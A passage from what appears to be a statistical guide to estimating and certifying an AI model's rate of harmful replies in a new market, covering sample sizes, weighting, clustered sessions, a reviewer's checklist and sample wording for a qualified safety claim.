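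Checking the results after every stage gives a bad model several chances to pass. A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing a model among the planned checks, which allows 1% each for five checks. The rule of three then uses 4.6 instead of 3, because the chance of seeing no harm when the true rate is at the limit must be 1% instead of 5%. So 300 sessions without harm would support a limit of about 1.5% instead of 1%.

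A labelled random sample of local sessions needs neither weights nor the covariate shift assumption, and even a small one is useful. With a single planned check, 300 sessions without harm support an upper limit of about 1%. The 1,000 source sessions without a case of the rarer harm gave a limit of 0.79%, but that limit holds only if raking estimated the overlap correctly and the harm was no more common in any cell of the new market than in the same cell of the source market.

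Small samples are less useful when the true rate is close to the limit. In a sample of 300, the model passes a 5% limit only if eight or fewer sessions are harmful. If the true rate is 4.08%, that happens about one time in seven. A sample of 300 is also too small to test the raking estimate closely. It would need about 23 harmful sessions, a rate of 7.7%, before its rate differed from the estimate by more than twice the standard error.

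With 1,260 sessions and an observed rate of 4.08%, the usual normal approximation puts the one-sided 95% limit at 5%:

4.08% + 1.645 × √(0.0408 × 0.9592 / 1,260) = 5.0%

An exact binomial calculation gives 5.1% for that sample, and getting below 5% takes about 1,550 sessions. The developer must also choose the sample size before seeing the observed rate, which could easily be higher than the true one. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 3,300 sessions if the true rate is 4.08%, but only about 400 if it is 2.5%. The weighted estimate is useful for planning the sample size, because a developer who expected the source rate of 2.5% would collect far too few sessions.

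These sample sizes assume independent sessions, but sessions from the same user are correlated. The safest way to support a claim about the rate per session is to draw sessions at random from the full log and enlarge the sample to allow for repeat users. With the earlier figures of five sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 1,260 sessions to about 1,760. Taking one session from each user would avoid the correlation, but the analyst would then have to weight each session by that user's total number of sessions.

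### A reviewer's checklist

1. Read the claim. It should name the harm, the unit, the population, the period, the model version and the limit. Send it back if a rate per session could pass for a rate per user.
2. Ask how the source sessions were chosen for labelling, and whether the starting weights correct for it.
3. Compare each target figure with its written record. A census share of residents is not a share of sessions.
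4. Find the groups that exist in the target but are missing or scarce in the source sample. Ask what the developer did about them.
5. Recompute the weighted averages, and look at the largest weights. Ask how many harmful sessions are behind the estimate.
6. Ask for a second estimate with a different distance function, and for the identified range if important combinations are missing.
7. Check that the interval includes the error in the target figures, and that the method suits the number of harmful sessions.
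8. See the back-tests for every market, including the worst one. Ask when the developer fixed the method.
9. Ask how far harm rates could rise before the market reached the limit, and compare that with the changes between existing markets.
10. Look at the groups with the highest harm rates as well as the average.
11. Ask for any labelled outcomes from the new market. If there are none, don't accept the word "certified".
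12. Read the plan for measuring the local rate after launch. It should give a sample size, a date and a result that would stop the launch.

### Wording a qualified claim

For the constructed example, an honest statement before launch might be:

> Our evidence does not show that the harm rate in the new market would be below our 5% limit. We estimate that 4.1% of adults' sessions there would contain a harmful reply, as defined in version 2 of our harm guide, in the first three months after launch. The estimate uses 1,000 labelled sessions from our existing market, 25 of them harmful, weighted to match the new market's shares of sessions from over-60s and from non-native speakers. We don't know how many sessions come from people in both groups, so the rate could be from 2.5% to 5.5%, and sampling error raises the 95% upper limit to 9.0%. These figures assume that the two target shares are exact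 and that users of the same age and language group have the same harm rate in both markets. We have not tested the second assumption in the new market. The figures also don't cover kinds of harm that are absent from our existing records.

The 9.0% is the Fay–Feuer limit for the largest possible overlap. If the developer later labels 1,600 independent, randomly chosen local sessions and finds 65 harmful ones, the statement can be much shorter:

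> In a random sample of 1,600 sessions from the new market's first three months, reviewers found a harmful reply in 65 (4.1%). With 95% confidence, the rate for that period was below 5%. The result applies to model version 4.1 and to the harms defined in version 2 of our guide.
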